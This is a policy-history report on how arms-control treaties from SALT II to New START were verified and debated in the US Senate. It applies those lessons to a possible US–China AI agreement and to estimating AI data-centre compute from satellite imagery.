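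Senator Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, thought nothing could make up for the loss of the posts and called verification impossible. His objection assumed that verifying the treaty required everything the posts had provided. But the administration was asking senators to trust that replacements still under development would arrive on time and be good enough.

### Encryption and John Glenn

The loss of the posts also made an existing dispute more serious. The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of the telemetry from its missile tests, so recording the signals from a listening post or satellite would not reveal what they meant. In April 1979 Newsweek described the encryption as the last issue holding up the treaty.

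Article XV of SALT II was a compromise that let either side encrypt telemetry, except where this impeded verification of the treaty. A critic interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* called the clause a "Catch 22". To object to an encrypted signal, the United States had to argue that it contained information relevant to the treaty, which was hard to show without reading it. American analysts could partly get around this by comparing tests. If the Soviets had sent fuel data openly in one series and then encrypted the same channel in the next, the change was grounds for a complaint.

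A ban on encryption would not have guaranteed access either. Robinson (1979) reported in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* that the Soviet Union was developing a way to record test data on board a missile and drop the tapes by parachute. That would leave no radio signal to intercept.

John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, pressed these problems harder than any other senator. He had spent hundreds of hours studying verification, and many colleagues looked to him for guidance. He wanted to support the treaty, but he planned to use a speech at a submarine christening in April to express "very serious doubts" about verification after the loss of Iran and to offer three proposals. Carter spoke to him by phone for half an hour and persuaded him to drop those passages. At the ceremony, the president's wife, Rosalynn Carter, assured the audience that any treaty her husband signed would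 be verifiable.

By July, Glenn was considering three additions to the Senate's approval of the treaty. The first would urge Moscow not to encrypt telemetry. Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, reported a fallback under which the United States might encrypt whatever the Soviets encrypted. The second would require the administration to tell Congress when either side complained to the Standing Consultative Commission. The third would require advance notice of every ICBM test.

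The notice would have been an easy cooperative measure. The United States already announced its own tests, mainly because its missiles flew over international waters, while many Soviet missiles came down inside the Soviet Union. With advance notice, the Pentagon could have moved ships and aircraft into place and pointed as many satellites as possible at the test. That would have made up for some of the monitoring capability it had lost in Iran, without inspectors on Soviet soil.

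The difficulty was that Moscow would have to agree. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had warned senators at the start of the hearings that they could not "realistically expect" to improve the bargain by reopening it, according to NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.L.T. push in Senate*. In a secret meeting on October 25, the Foreign Relations Committee rejected two proposals from Glenn. One would have required Moscow not to impede American monitoring of telemetry. The other, on notice of tests, lost 10 to 5, as Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*. Administration officials called such changes "killer amendments" because they could have forced a long and perhaps fruitless renegotiation.

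### The case for adequacy

Brown told the Foreign Relations Committee in July that a new Soviet missile took about a decade to develop and 20 to 30 flights to test. He found it "inconceivable" that the Soviets could develop, produce, test and deploy one without American monitors noticing. He also claimed that the United States detected every new Soviet ICBM while it was still being designed. Glenn thought this played down telemetry, which intelligence analysts considered essential. The two were partly talking about different violations, and it is much easier to notice that a missile programme exists than to prove that one missile is 6% larger than its predecessor.

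Turner gave a more careful judgement in an unclassified letter to the committee's chairman, Frank Church, on August 1 (CIA, 1979). He wrote that American agencies could monitor most of the treaty's provisions well enough to be confident that cheating would not bring the Soviets "a substantial strategic advantage". He believed deterrence would keep Soviet leaders from violating the few others, because they would find the risks of cheating too high for the likely gain.

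The most thorough review came from the Senate's own intelligence committee, set up after SALT I. Its members had visited the negotiations in Geneva repeatedly, and they produced a secret study of 14 volumes. The unclassified summary, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings* (1979), appeared on October 5. It rated groups of provisions by how confidently the United States could monitor them under current Soviet practices:

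| Kind of provision | Confidence in monitoring |
|---|---|
| Most limits on numbers of weapons | High or high-moderate |
| Most limits on the characteristics of weapons | High to moderate |
| Some provisions, which the public summary did not name | Low |

The committee explained that these terms described the chance of detection or the uncertainty of a measurement, not military importance. A senator could accept low confidence in verifying a trivial rule and still worry about moderate confidence in verifying a vital one. Later writers sometimes treated the two as the same. The Congressional Research Service (1982) wrote that experts expressed the "adequacy" of verification in levels of confidence, from high to very low. But a government that knows exactly how well a sensor works must still decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate.

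The ratings also depended on Soviet behaviour. New methods of concealment could reduce confidence, and the treaty permitted some of them. Several changes at once could "greatly complicate" the monitoring of weapons' characteristics. The committee warned that parts of the American monitoring system were fragile and needed backups. But it also found that the treaty improved American monitoring overall, because without the treaty the Soviets could conceal their forces as much as they liked. This comparison helped the treaty's supporters, since senators who rejected SALT II would still have needed to know what missiles the Soviet Union was building and would have had a harder time finding out.

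The committee never said whether verification was adequate. One Senate source told Mohr (1979), in *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact*, that the findings did not use the word "verification", but the published text does. Senators widely assumed that the committee had softened its wording to satisfy the treaty's opponents. Some opponents, including Garn, had considered writing a minority report before agreeing to a unanimous one. The White House nevertheless announced the same day that the findings justified its view that SALT II was "adequately verifiable" (*Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). Glenn, who had attended most of the committee's meetings, concluded that fully adequate monitoring still depended too much on systems under development.

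### Why 1979 was harder than 1972

Verification became more controversial after SALT I even though the technology for it improved. American analysts still relied on satellite photographs, radar and intercepted signals, but the satellites were better, and the Intelligence Committee found that this had made estimates of Soviet forces more accurate since 1970.

One reason was that SALT II required more capable monitoring technology. In 1972 monitors mostly had to count launchers, and the silo rule allowed changes of 10 to 15%. SALT II also required them to measure characteristics of missiles in flight to within 5%. A more detailed treaty closes loopholes, but monitors need separate evidence for each new rule. The same would be true of an AI deal that went beyond counting data centres to limit the training methods used inside them. Negotiators could still leave some rules vague on purpose. The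 Intelligence Committee found that both governments had avoided precise wording in places to keep their own weapons programmes flexible.

Senators also trusted Moscow less after the compliance disputes of the 1970s, and they had learned that American forecasts could be wrong. The SS-19 had been a surprise, and so had the SS-N-8, a new Soviet submarine missile with a longer range than expected. In SALT I the United States had let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines partly because of the Soviets' geographical disadvantage, which the missile's longer range reduced. In both cases American monitors had failed to predict what the Soviets could build without breaking the rules. The committee wanted outside experts to draw up "cheating scenarios" so that analysts would know which warning signs to look for.

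The loss of the Iranian posts also exposed a weakness that had attracted little attention in 1972. Unlike a satellite, a listening post abroad needs a host government's permission. The treaty's ban on interference did not protect the posts, because they were closed by a revolution in Iran and not by a Soviet violation. Senator John Warner noted that the Soviets did not recognise posts in other countries as national technical means. The Intelligence Committee pointed out that SALT II, like the 1972 agreements, did not specify which systems the term covered. If an AI deal relied on information from a third country, a change of government there could similarly undermine it.

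### Why the Senate never voted

In July Senator Joseph Biden predicted that verification would be "the cutting issue" in committee and on the Senate floor. But by the end of the month, according to Marsh, Biden and another Democrat, James Exon, had concluded that the treaty was verifiable. Barry Goldwater, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, had reached the same conclusion but still intended to vote against the treaty.

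Other senators set conditions for their support. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, asked for real growth of 4 to 5% in the defence budget. Critics on the Armed Services Committee pressed Brown on what they saw as imbalances and omissions, as Kaiser (1979) reported in *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*. One omission was the Soviet Backfire bomber, which some critics thought could reach the United States. The old complaint about Soviet throw weight also remained, because equal numbers of launchers did not mean equal payloads.

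Several senators then refused to vote for the treaty while a Soviet brigade remained in Cuba. In early October the majority leader, Robert Byrd, announced that he would not schedule a vote until he had seen the administration's military spending plans. Byrd had discussed verification with Brezhnev in person on July 4. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* describes their conversation as tense at times. But when Byrd endorsed the treaty on October 25, he said that his last concerns had been about American forces, and that Carter had settled them by promising in writing to go ahead with new missiles.

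The Foreign Relations Committee published its report on November 19, with minority views attached (*Salt II Treaty*, 1979). A committee source had told Guidry that Church could count on "eight unshakable votes", a bare majority of the 15 members. In the full Senate, where the treaty needed 67 votes if everyone voted, a source thought the result "too close to call". According to the Office of the Historian, the administration was also trying to answer a letter from 19 senators setting out serious concerns. If all 19 had voted no, opponents would have needed 15 more votes to block the treaty.

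The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked Byrd to delay floor consideration of the treaty, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The invasion was the immediate reason, and by then many of the treaty's opponents had objections that better monitoring could not resolve. Verification still mattered because, in a close vote, the treaty would need the support of senators like Glenn, who had said his vote would depend on whether the United States could rebuild the monitoring capability it had lost in Iran. Brown estimated that it would rebuild enough of that capability by about April 1980, three months after Carter asked for the delay.

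## The Senate and adequacy from the INF Treaty to New START

By 1988, when the Senate next voted on a major nuclear arms treaty, the Soviet Union had agreed to let American inspectors in, but the argument about verification continued. Over the next 22 years, senators approved the INF Treaty, START I and New START and rejected a ban on nuclear tests. In every debate, opponents could point to something that inspectors or instruments might miss.

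### The INF Treaty, 1988

The INF Treaty required the United States to destroy 859 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,836. American inspectors could count the declared missiles, watch the Soviets destroy them and return to the old sites at short notice. They could also permanently monitor the factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile the treaty banned. The inspections applied only to specified locations, according to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* to the Senate.

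Critics therefore concentrated on missiles that Moscow might not have declared. The Soviets reported 650 SS-20s. According to press clippings in a CIA file, the CIA and the State Department put the total at about 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200. If the higher estimate was right, Moscow was hiding at least 350. One newspaper, citing unnamed sources, reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had pressed the DIA's director to lower the estimate and that the director had refused.

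The administration answered with Paul Nitze's argument that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles or train crews to use them. Officials expected such missiles to lose value within three years and become useless within ten. One opponent, whose speech appears in *Messages from the President* (1988), complained that this left the United States vulnerable for a decade and called the relevant provision "the trust clause not the verification clause". But critics also pointed out that the Soviets could aim permitted SS-25 missiles at the same targets, in which case a hidden SS-20 would have added little to the threat.

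The Senate's intelligence committee held 48 sessions on the INF Treaty and wrote a secret 350-page report. In May 1988 its two leaders, David Boren and William Cohen, recommended delaying the floor debate because of a dispute over inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *INF Treaty in Trouble*. Senators then helped draft the American negotiating position. The *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1989) says their work secured the right to inspect SS-25s leaving Votkinsk, which made it harder to ship a banned missile disguised as a permitted one. The committee also got the administration to pay for more intelligence collection.

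Verification problems were also one reason the United States agreed to give up ground-launched cruise missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails*. Senators voted 69 to 28 against an amendment to exempt the conventional missiles.

Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, proposed holding up the treaty until the president certified that the Soviet SS-20 figures were accurate. This was close to demanding complete verification. The Senate set the amendment aside by 81 votes to 13 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 572*). Four days later, on May 27, it approved the treaty by 93 to 5 (Voteview's *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 586*).

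Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. American intelligence later detected Russia's banned missile, the 9M729, but Russia still deployed several battalions of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Effective verification was supposed to deny a violator the benefit of cheating, and detection did not do that in this case.

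### START I, 1992

START I limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Nitze had expected such a treaty to need closer monitoring than the INF Treaty, because inspectors would have to count permitted weapons as well as look for banned ones. START I allowed ten inspections a year to check the number of warheads on missiles, and continuous monitoring at plants that assembled mobile ICBMs. It also required both sides to broadcast telemetry from missile tests, mostly unencrypted, and to exchange tapes of it. These rules largely settled the dispute over encryption that had troubled John Glenn in 1979.

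The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty* (1992) found that American intelligence could count deployed silo-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers with "virtual certainty", but that its ability to count spare mobile ICBMs, which Russia could keep in storage, was "questionable". The CIA's director, Robert Gates, could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage, but said the Soviets had probably not hidden several hundred or more.

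American negotiators had tried to reduce this uncertainty by asking to monitor the plants that made rocket motors. They dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on two American bombers, the B-1 and B-2. The United States also kept its sea-launched cruise missiles out of the treaty, partly because it could not find a limit it could verify and partly because it wanted to keep the missiles.

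The committee asked how many hidden missiles would be militarily significant, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not give a number. They said only that the Russians had little military incentive to cheat. The committee would have preferred the chiefs to set a threshold, ideally before intelligence analysts worked out what cheating was feasible. Without a threshold, it is hard to know what officials meant when they called START I effectively verifiable, since that standard depends on detecting significant violations.

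The committee said it was confident mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed. It wrote that the same gaps would "prompt much more concern" if the country were still united, aggressive and militarily effective. It also worried that Russia might be continuing a secret biological weapons programme, a sign that the military could break an agreement with or without its civilian leaders' approval. The Senate approved START I on October 1, 1992, by 93 votes to 6.

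### The test ban, 1999

President Clinton sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in September 1997. The treaty prohibited all nuclear explosions, however small. An international network of sensors would monitor for tests, and a member could request an on-site inspection, but 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council would have to approve it.

Small explosions were the main verification problem. Underground tests shake the ground, but so do earthquakes and mining blasts, and small tremors are far more common than large ones. A state could also muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. An explosion in solid rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave, but in a cavity the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls and pushes on them more gently. If the cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 70, a test equal to 1,000 tonnes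 of conventional explosive would look like one of about 14 tonnes.

Daley describes how each side used the possibility of hiding a nuclear test in an underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without leaving other traces, and what a state would risk if it failed. Both sides made technical claims, but they could not settle by science alone how much risk to accept. One supporter conceded during the Senate debate that monitoring would miss some low-yield tests, but argued that the United States would still be better off on balance.

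Many opponents mainly objected that the United States needed to test its own weapons, a concern that even perfect monitoring of Russia and China would not have answered. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, made this argument when he opened the case against the treaty on October 8. He quoted six former defence secretaries, who wrote that confidence in the American stockpile "would inevitably decline" without tests (Congressional Record, 1999). He also cited a finding that about a third of the nuclear weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests to fix problems after deployment.

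The schedule gave supporters little time to win anyone over. According to the Acronym Institute, the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, had polled colleagues and was fairly confident that a quick vote would favour opponents. Lott expected 15 or 16 hours of debate and said most treaties got less. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, replied that the INF Treaty had received 23 days of hearings and nine days on the floor, and START I 19 days of hearings and five on the floor (Congressional Record, October 13, 1999). On October 13, senators voted 55 to 45, along party lines, to return to the test ban treaty, and then rejected it by 51 votes to 48, which left it 19 votes short of the two thirds it needed (Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*).

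Many Republicans who voted no still wanted the United States to continue its own moratorium on testing (International Information Programs, *Congressional Report*, 1999). A moratorium gives Washington no additional way to check whether other countries are testing, but the United States could end it at any time. This suggests that these senators were more worried about a lasting commitment than about undetected tests.

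The network has since detected North Korean tests, the first of which, in 2006, had a yield of less than 1,000 tonnes. This is good evidence that the network can detect ordinary tests of about that size. It is weaker evidence that the network can detect muffled ones, because North Korea announced its tests and was not trying to hide them.

### New START, 2010

START I expired in December 2009, and American inspections in Russia ended with it. New START, signed the following April, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Critics called its monitoring weaker because it dropped or relaxed some of START I's most useful measures:

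| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk missile factory | Permanent American monitors | 48 hours' notice before a new missile left |
| Telemetry from missile tests | Both sides had to share nearly all of it | Sharing was largely optional |
| Warhead inspections | Checked that a missile carried no more than its assigned number | Counted the warheads actually on the missile |
| Identification numbers | On some missiles | On every missile and heavy bomber |

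New START also allowed fewer inspections. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee acknowledged these losses in *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, but gave reasons to accept them. Fewer Russian sites remained to be inspected, and some visits now combined work that had previously taken two. The monitors at Votkinsk had mattered partly because START I capped mobile missiles separately, which New START did not. Russia had also made clear years earlier that it wanted the monitors to leave.

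The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Must Scrutinize Deeply Flawed New START Verification Measures* warned that Russia might have far more than 1,550 warheads by the end of the treaty's ten years without the United States detecting them all. It cited similar concerns from Senators Kit Bond and John McCain. The committee agreed that American intelligence could not tell exactly how many warheads Russia had deployed, but thought inspections would make a large violation risky.

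The inspection system was much better at catching large violations than small ones, as the adequacy standard requires. Suppose Russia put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors chose ten missiles a year at random. They would have about a 35% chance of missing every altered missile in the first year (0.9<sup>10</sup>), and about a 4% chance over three years (0.9<sup>30</sup>). If Russia altered only one missile in a hundred, the chance of missing them all over three years would be 74%.

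Finding an altered missile might not have proved that Russia was cheating. Under New START, Russia could put different numbers of warheads on missiles of the same type. An inspector who found four warheads on a missile declared to carry three might have discovered cheating or a clerical error. The committee thought several such discoveries would suggest a pattern but might still not prove one.

Robert Gates, by then defence secretary, told the committee that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way because of the treaty's verification measures and the strength of American forces. Extra Russian warheads would have "little or no effect" on submarines at sea, and the United States could respond by loading more warheads onto its own missiles. The judgement that the treaty was "effectively verifiable" therefore rested partly on America's ability to withstand and respond to cheating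 that the monitors missed.

Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued that shelving New START would not improve verification, because negotiating better terms would take years, with no inspections in the meantime. He said shelving the treaty would also weaken the legal protection of satellites, because several of the treaties that banned interference with them had already lapsed or never entered into force. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, similarly told the Foreign Relations Committee that without the treaty, Russian forces would be unconstrained and the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing".

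This is a good answer to anyone who objects only to weak monitoring, because the United States would have to watch Russia's missiles with or without a treaty. It is a weaker answer to someone who thinks the treaty's limits would hurt the United States more than Russia, because that person has to weigh the extra information against what the United States gives up to get it.

The committee approved New START by 14 votes to 4 on September 16 (Woolf 2010, *The New START Treaty*). It recommended that the president certify every year that American monitoring was good enough to give timely warning of a Russian build-up. On December 22 the full Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with only Republicans voting against it.

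### Technology, stakes or politics

Nancy Gallagher, a historian of verification whose work Daley summarises, argues that monitoring technology does not determine how much verification is adequate. Technical evidence sets bounds on the argument, since sensors have detection limits and evasion takes effort and resources. Within those bounds, political actors decide how much doubt to tolerate and sometimes exploit real uncertainty to get the outcome they want.

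| Treaty | Main remaining doubt | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Undeclared SS-20s | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | Stored mobile missiles, and warheads on each missile | 93–6 |
| Test ban, 1999 | Very small or muffled explosions | 48–51 |
| New START, 2010 | Stored mobile missiles, and warheads on each missile | 71–26 |

Senate votes on arms control treaties did not track the verification technology available. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2 in 1972, although it provided for no inspectors, and rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, although it provided for a worldwide sensor network. START I and New START left much the same two gaps in verification, but many more senators opposed New START. Part of the difference may be that New START gave up some access that START I had provided.

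The stakes explain more. The intelligence committee accepted the gaps in START I's verification because Russia had become less threatening, and Gates accepted those in New START's because American submarines could survive even if Russia cheated undetected. But if the stakes were decisive, New START should have passed easily, since the Foreign Relations Committee believed that neither country seriously expected the other to contemplate nuclear war.

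Party politics fits the pattern of votes best. Republican presidents submitted the two treaties that passed almost unanimously, and Democrats submitted the two that met heavy Republican opposition. Four votes cannot prove that party was the cause, because the treaties also had different requirements. For example, the INF Treaty removed more than twice as many Soviet missiles as American ones, while the test ban would have stopped the United States from testing nuclear weapons.

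Gallagher's thesis therefore fits the Senate votes fairly well, but technical limits on verification had more influence on what the treaties contained. They helped broaden the INF ban and keep sea-launched cruise missiles out of START I. By the time senators voted, negotiators had removed some of the restrictions that would have been hardest to verify.

### How an AI deal could get through Congress

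The sixth premise was that governments and legislatures would accept the doubt that outside monitoring leaves. In the United States, this depends partly on the legal form of the deal:

- **A treaty** can fail with only 34 votes against it. Since New START lost 26 votes even with inspectors, a treaty without them would have little room for further losses.
- **A joint resolution or ordinary law**, the route that Nixon used for the Interim Agreement, formally needs only a majority, but opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 votes.
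- **An agreement by the president alone** needs no vote. The AI incident channel and the Trump–Xi statement on military decisions took this form.

The third route would be hard to use for a serious restraint deal. A 1961 law bars the president from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. A commercial training run may not count as an armament, but Congress would probably have to act anyway, because Daley's record-keeping rules for laboratories and cloud providers would need national law. A president's promise to Beijing would not by itself bind a private company. The second route looks the most practical, because Congress could approve the deal and impose the duties on companies in the same law.

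An AI agreement would probably face a dispute over chip numbers like the one over SS-20s. If China declared its chip stock and two American agencies produced very different estimates, opponents would cite the higher one. They would also bring up China's record on earlier agreements, as Helms's allies did with the Soviet Union's.

Like small or muffled nuclear explosions, training runs could be hard to detect if a state splits them among several sites or if better algorithms reduce the compute they need. Daley expects opponents to make some demands that are meant to kill the deal but presented as engineering requirements. He proposes that experts agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, then publish how often the monitors catch them. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

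Kyl's objection would be the hardest to answer with better monitoring. Senators who believe American security depends on staying ahead in AI would oppose a cap even if satellites could observe every Chinese data centre. Krepon's reply would not persuade them, because a cap would also slow American progress. His reply would work better for an agreement like Daley's, which would not cap training runs.

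A deal without inspectors would have one clear advantage in Congress, because American companies would not have to admit Chinese inspectors. START I let Russia request a visit to any American facility, and in 1992 the intelligence committee asked how this would affect private companies with no defence contracts. Officials replied that the government would need the company's agreement, and that they did not expect such a request. Under an AI deal such requests would be constant, because private companies own most of the American data centres and models that Chinese inspectors would want to examine. Senators who wanted inspectors in China would have to accept them at OpenAI and Anthropic too, and some might prefer to rely on satellites.

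## What can be seen of AI data centres from outside

An agreement that relied on satellites would need something they could count. In 1972 that was missile silos, which are still hard to hide. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that researchers using open sources discovered 320 new silos in China in 2021.

A large AI data centre is much bigger than a missile silo and just as immobile. But a silo holds at most one missile, whereas two data centres that look alike may contain very different amounts of compute. Monitors could count data centres instead of silos only if they could find them and judge their capacity from outside.

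### What each feature reveals

A data centre's main hall is usually the largest building on the site, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often pale to reflect sunlight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A warehouse can look much the same, but normally has only lorries and loading bays around its edges. Some data centres look different, such as a Meta site in Ohio that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes as partly housed in weatherproof tents.

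The power connection is more informative. A data centre needs a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of grid electricity. In the United States this is usually an open grey lot full of metal frames and cables. At Colossus, an xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, one of them planned for 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third, similar in size, could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's announcements supported this. But a substation may also serve other sites nearby, and its cables may run underground. In China and the United Arab Emirates, builders often put substations indoors.

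Rows of container-like boxes beside the hall are usually diesel generators, which keep the chips running if the grid fails. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. However, Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute tracks AI data centres, notes that the largest sites increasingly have much less backup than that.

Some sites get their main power from gas turbines, which are large and have round exhaust stacks. In April 2025, photographs taken from a hired aircraft showed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, although the company had permits for only 15. It began removing the extra turbines after complaints, and an image from that October showed 12. A foreign monitor could not fly an aircraft over China, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that a satellite could also have counted the turbines.

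Cooling equipment is the best guide to how much power a site uses. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip turns into heat, so a site that draws 100 MW has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat. Cooling towers have a few large fans, while air-cooled chillers have many small ones, which analysts can count only in images with pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. But water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors, out of sight, and Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external fans even though it can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

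Thermal satellites can show whether the equipment is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released one of a Texas bitcoin mine with a resolution of 3.5 metres, sharp enough to distinguish active chillers and transformers from dormant ones. Another clue, suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is that a data centre may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day because its chips never stop. But heat alone would not have distinguished the mine from a large AI data centre, which would also have had hot chillers and transformers.

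Construction is the easiest activity to see. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof before they install the cooling, so a series of images shows their progress. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, which have ten-metre pixels, can show cleared land and new buildings. For the sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1,000 MW ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

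Smaller projects give monitors less notice. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a visit to a campus in Ulanqab whose developer had delivered the first 120 MW within a year. The campus's cooling design has no central chillers, which may make its power harder to estimate from above. The surrounding industrial zone had nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data centre projects. A monitor could see construction on that scale but could not easily tell which lorries were carrying AI chips.

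### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI combines these clues to estimate the capacity of individual sites. It works in five steps:

1. **Find the site.** Researchers start with news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases. If they know only the rough location, they search images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.
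2. **Count the cooling units.** They identify the type of equipment, then count the units and measure or count the fans.
3. **Estimate the power.** A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The researchers multiply this by the number of units. They then divide by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies, which leaves the IT power, meaning the power available to the computers themselves.
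4. **Identify the chips.** If the owner has not disclosed them, the researchers assume that the site contains whatever chips that company was acquiring about three months before the site opened.
5. **Convert power into compute.** They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server and the network. They then convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents.

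Suppose a site's cooling equipment implies 100 MW of IT power. If each chip draws 1 kW, and the rest of the equipment raises that by a factor of 1.74 (which Epoch AI often uses), the site can power about 57,500 chips. If each chip performs like 2.5 H100s, that makes about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

The third step could introduce a large error, because product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere between half and twice the model's estimate. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been closer than that. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, its researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW. In other cases where the researchers had a reference value, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it.

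These results are encouraging, but Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it may be less accurate on unfamiliar designs. The model has also produced large errors when researchers misidentified equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025, the database covered about 15%, with 13 sites holding about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered. Coverage reached 44% in September 2026, with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

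The other 54% is not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritises the largest sites, most of them in the United States, and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centres below 100 MW are missing only because nobody has catalogued them yet. But the 46% also overstates what satellites could find alone, because the researchers often start from an announcement or a news story, and a state breaking an agreement would try to prevent both.

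China is a better guide to how the method would work with less help. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of what open sources can verify. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count found more than 1,000 facilities totalling over 24,000 MW. American intelligence agencies presumably know more, but the public cannot judge how much more.

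### Tests in Ajman, Memphis and Inner Mongolia

The Federation of American Scientists tested whether satellite images could check a data centre developer's claims about its own site. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site, so the claim was accurate. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had said the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

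This is good evidence that satellites could check a declared construction schedule. The analyst knew where to look, though, so it is not evidence that they could find an undeclared site. According to the study, images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch because many of the buildings look too generic.

The study compared Epoch AI's cooling-based estimate of the power at Colossus with a published figure of 300 MW. The estimate ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which included the published figure, but the top of the range was two and a half times the bottom.

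Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, was harder to assess from outside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the north zone they could see few cooling towers, and none on some roofs, so they concluded those buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

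The images also helped show which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts" around them, a sign that they were turning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first of the four buildings was running by June 2025, and the third by August 2026. In March 2026 analysts judged that one building was not yet fully operational, partly because a crane still stood over it.

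Cottier and Bye estimated that the three running buildings held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent in total to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Horinger shows that the method can produce an estimate for a site in China, but the estimate's accuracy can't be checked because nobody has published the true figure.

Much of the evidence behind that number came from sources other than satellites. Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales. Epoch AI also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported average for the area, so it expects the four buildings to use 216 MW instead of 286 MW. It dated the completion of the fourth building from a local government announcement. If China wanted to conceal its capacity, it could stop publishing such details.

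The type of chip matters most when estimating a data centre's computing power from outside. Horinger uses 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kW each. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has 1,246 MW for 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.84 kW each. If Horinger's Huawei buildings contained the same chips as Colossus 2, the same power and cooling would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000, and the buildings could look identical from above. To know which figure was right, monitors would have to find out what chips China had made or bought.

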